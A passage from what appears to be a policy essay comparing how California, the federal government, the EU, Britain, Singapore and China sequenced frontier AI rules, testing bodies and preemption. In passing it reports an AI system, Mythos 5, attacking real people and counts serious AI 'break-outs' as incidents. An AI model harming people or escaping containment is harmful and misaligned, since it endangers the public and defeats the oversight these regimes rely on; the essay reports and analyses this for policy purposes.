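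| Yearly outside audits | Common standards and qualified auditors | No common standards and very few auditors |

If Congress displaced state law first, California could lose rules that already work while the federal agency was still hiring. The blueprint would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan expects years of lawsuits over that phrase unless Congress defines it precisely. For example, a developer might argue that the phrase covers a California consumer-protection case about an AI travel agent.

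Khan also worries about who will develop the missing measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with frontier developers, partly using their data. Some cooperation is unavoidable, because few people elsewhere have the expertise. But a test of whether AI is dangerously close to improving itself would determine which companies faced restrictions, so the developers have a strong interest in how CAISI designs it. Khan wants CAISI to keep the final say, publish its methods and have independent experts check them.

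To address the problem of timing, OpenAI's blueprint would build up CAISI's staff, funding and computing power before making tests compulsory, and would displace state laws only when the federal framework is "in place". The dispute is over what "in place" means. If it means that Congress has passed the law, California's rules could end several years before CAISI can do the work. If it means that CAISI can do the work, those rules would stay in force until then.

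Congress could write the second meaning into the law by letting each state rule lapse only once its federal replacement is operating. This resembles the Commission's idea of tying Europe's high-risk duties to finished standards, and has a similar weakness, since somebody has to decide when the replacement is ready, and companies or states may benefit from disputing that decision. Delay would do less harm here, though, because state law would still protect people in the meantime.

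### Britain, Singapore and China

Britain built testing capacity first. It founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 without waiting for a law on frontier models. The institute pays more than the EU's AI Office, and its priority access to national supercomputers lets it run large experiments, including those that investigated why Mythos 5 attacked real people. But it has depended largely on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models, and it has no power to stop a release if it finds a danger.

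Singapore started with voluntary guidance. It published a general AI framework in 2019, one for generative AI in 2024 and one for agents in January 2026. Because all three are voluntary, Singapore's experience provides little evidence about how to deal with careless companies.

China began with registration and rules for particular services. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to file details with the internet regulator. China added rules for synthetic media in January 2023 and for public generative AI services that August, using the same filing system. Because officials started with a register, they could extend it to each new technology. A central purpose of these rules is political control of information, but a democracy could copy the order without sharing that purpose.

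### Why the records are hard to compare

These governments had different aims. The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights across a single market, while SB 53 concentrates on catastrophes. The federal government has put more weight on keeping America's lead in AI. A low number of catastrophic incidents would be good news in California, but it wouldn't show whether software that screens job applicants had treated Europeans fairly.

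The same few companies also answer to several governments. OpenAI is subject to California's law and the EU's rules, and has made promises to the White House. If it improves the security of its tests next year, each government could claim credit, and so could the customers and journalists who complained. Britain's institute and METR may also have influenced the change.

Even a large change in the number of incidents could be luck. Suppose developers have five serious break-outs a year on average, each independent of the others. With no change in safety, they would have two or fewer in about one year out of eight. A government that passed a law and saw break-outs fall from five to two would have only weak evidence that the law worked. The number could also rise after a good law because companies had started looking for incidents and reporting them.

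Nobody has measured how much harm each sequence avoided. To estimate it, researchers would need to know what developers would have done under different rules, but there are too few governments to compare and their records are too short. The dates show that European standards took longer than planned and that SB 53 took a year to replace SB 1047, but not whether anyone was safer as a result.
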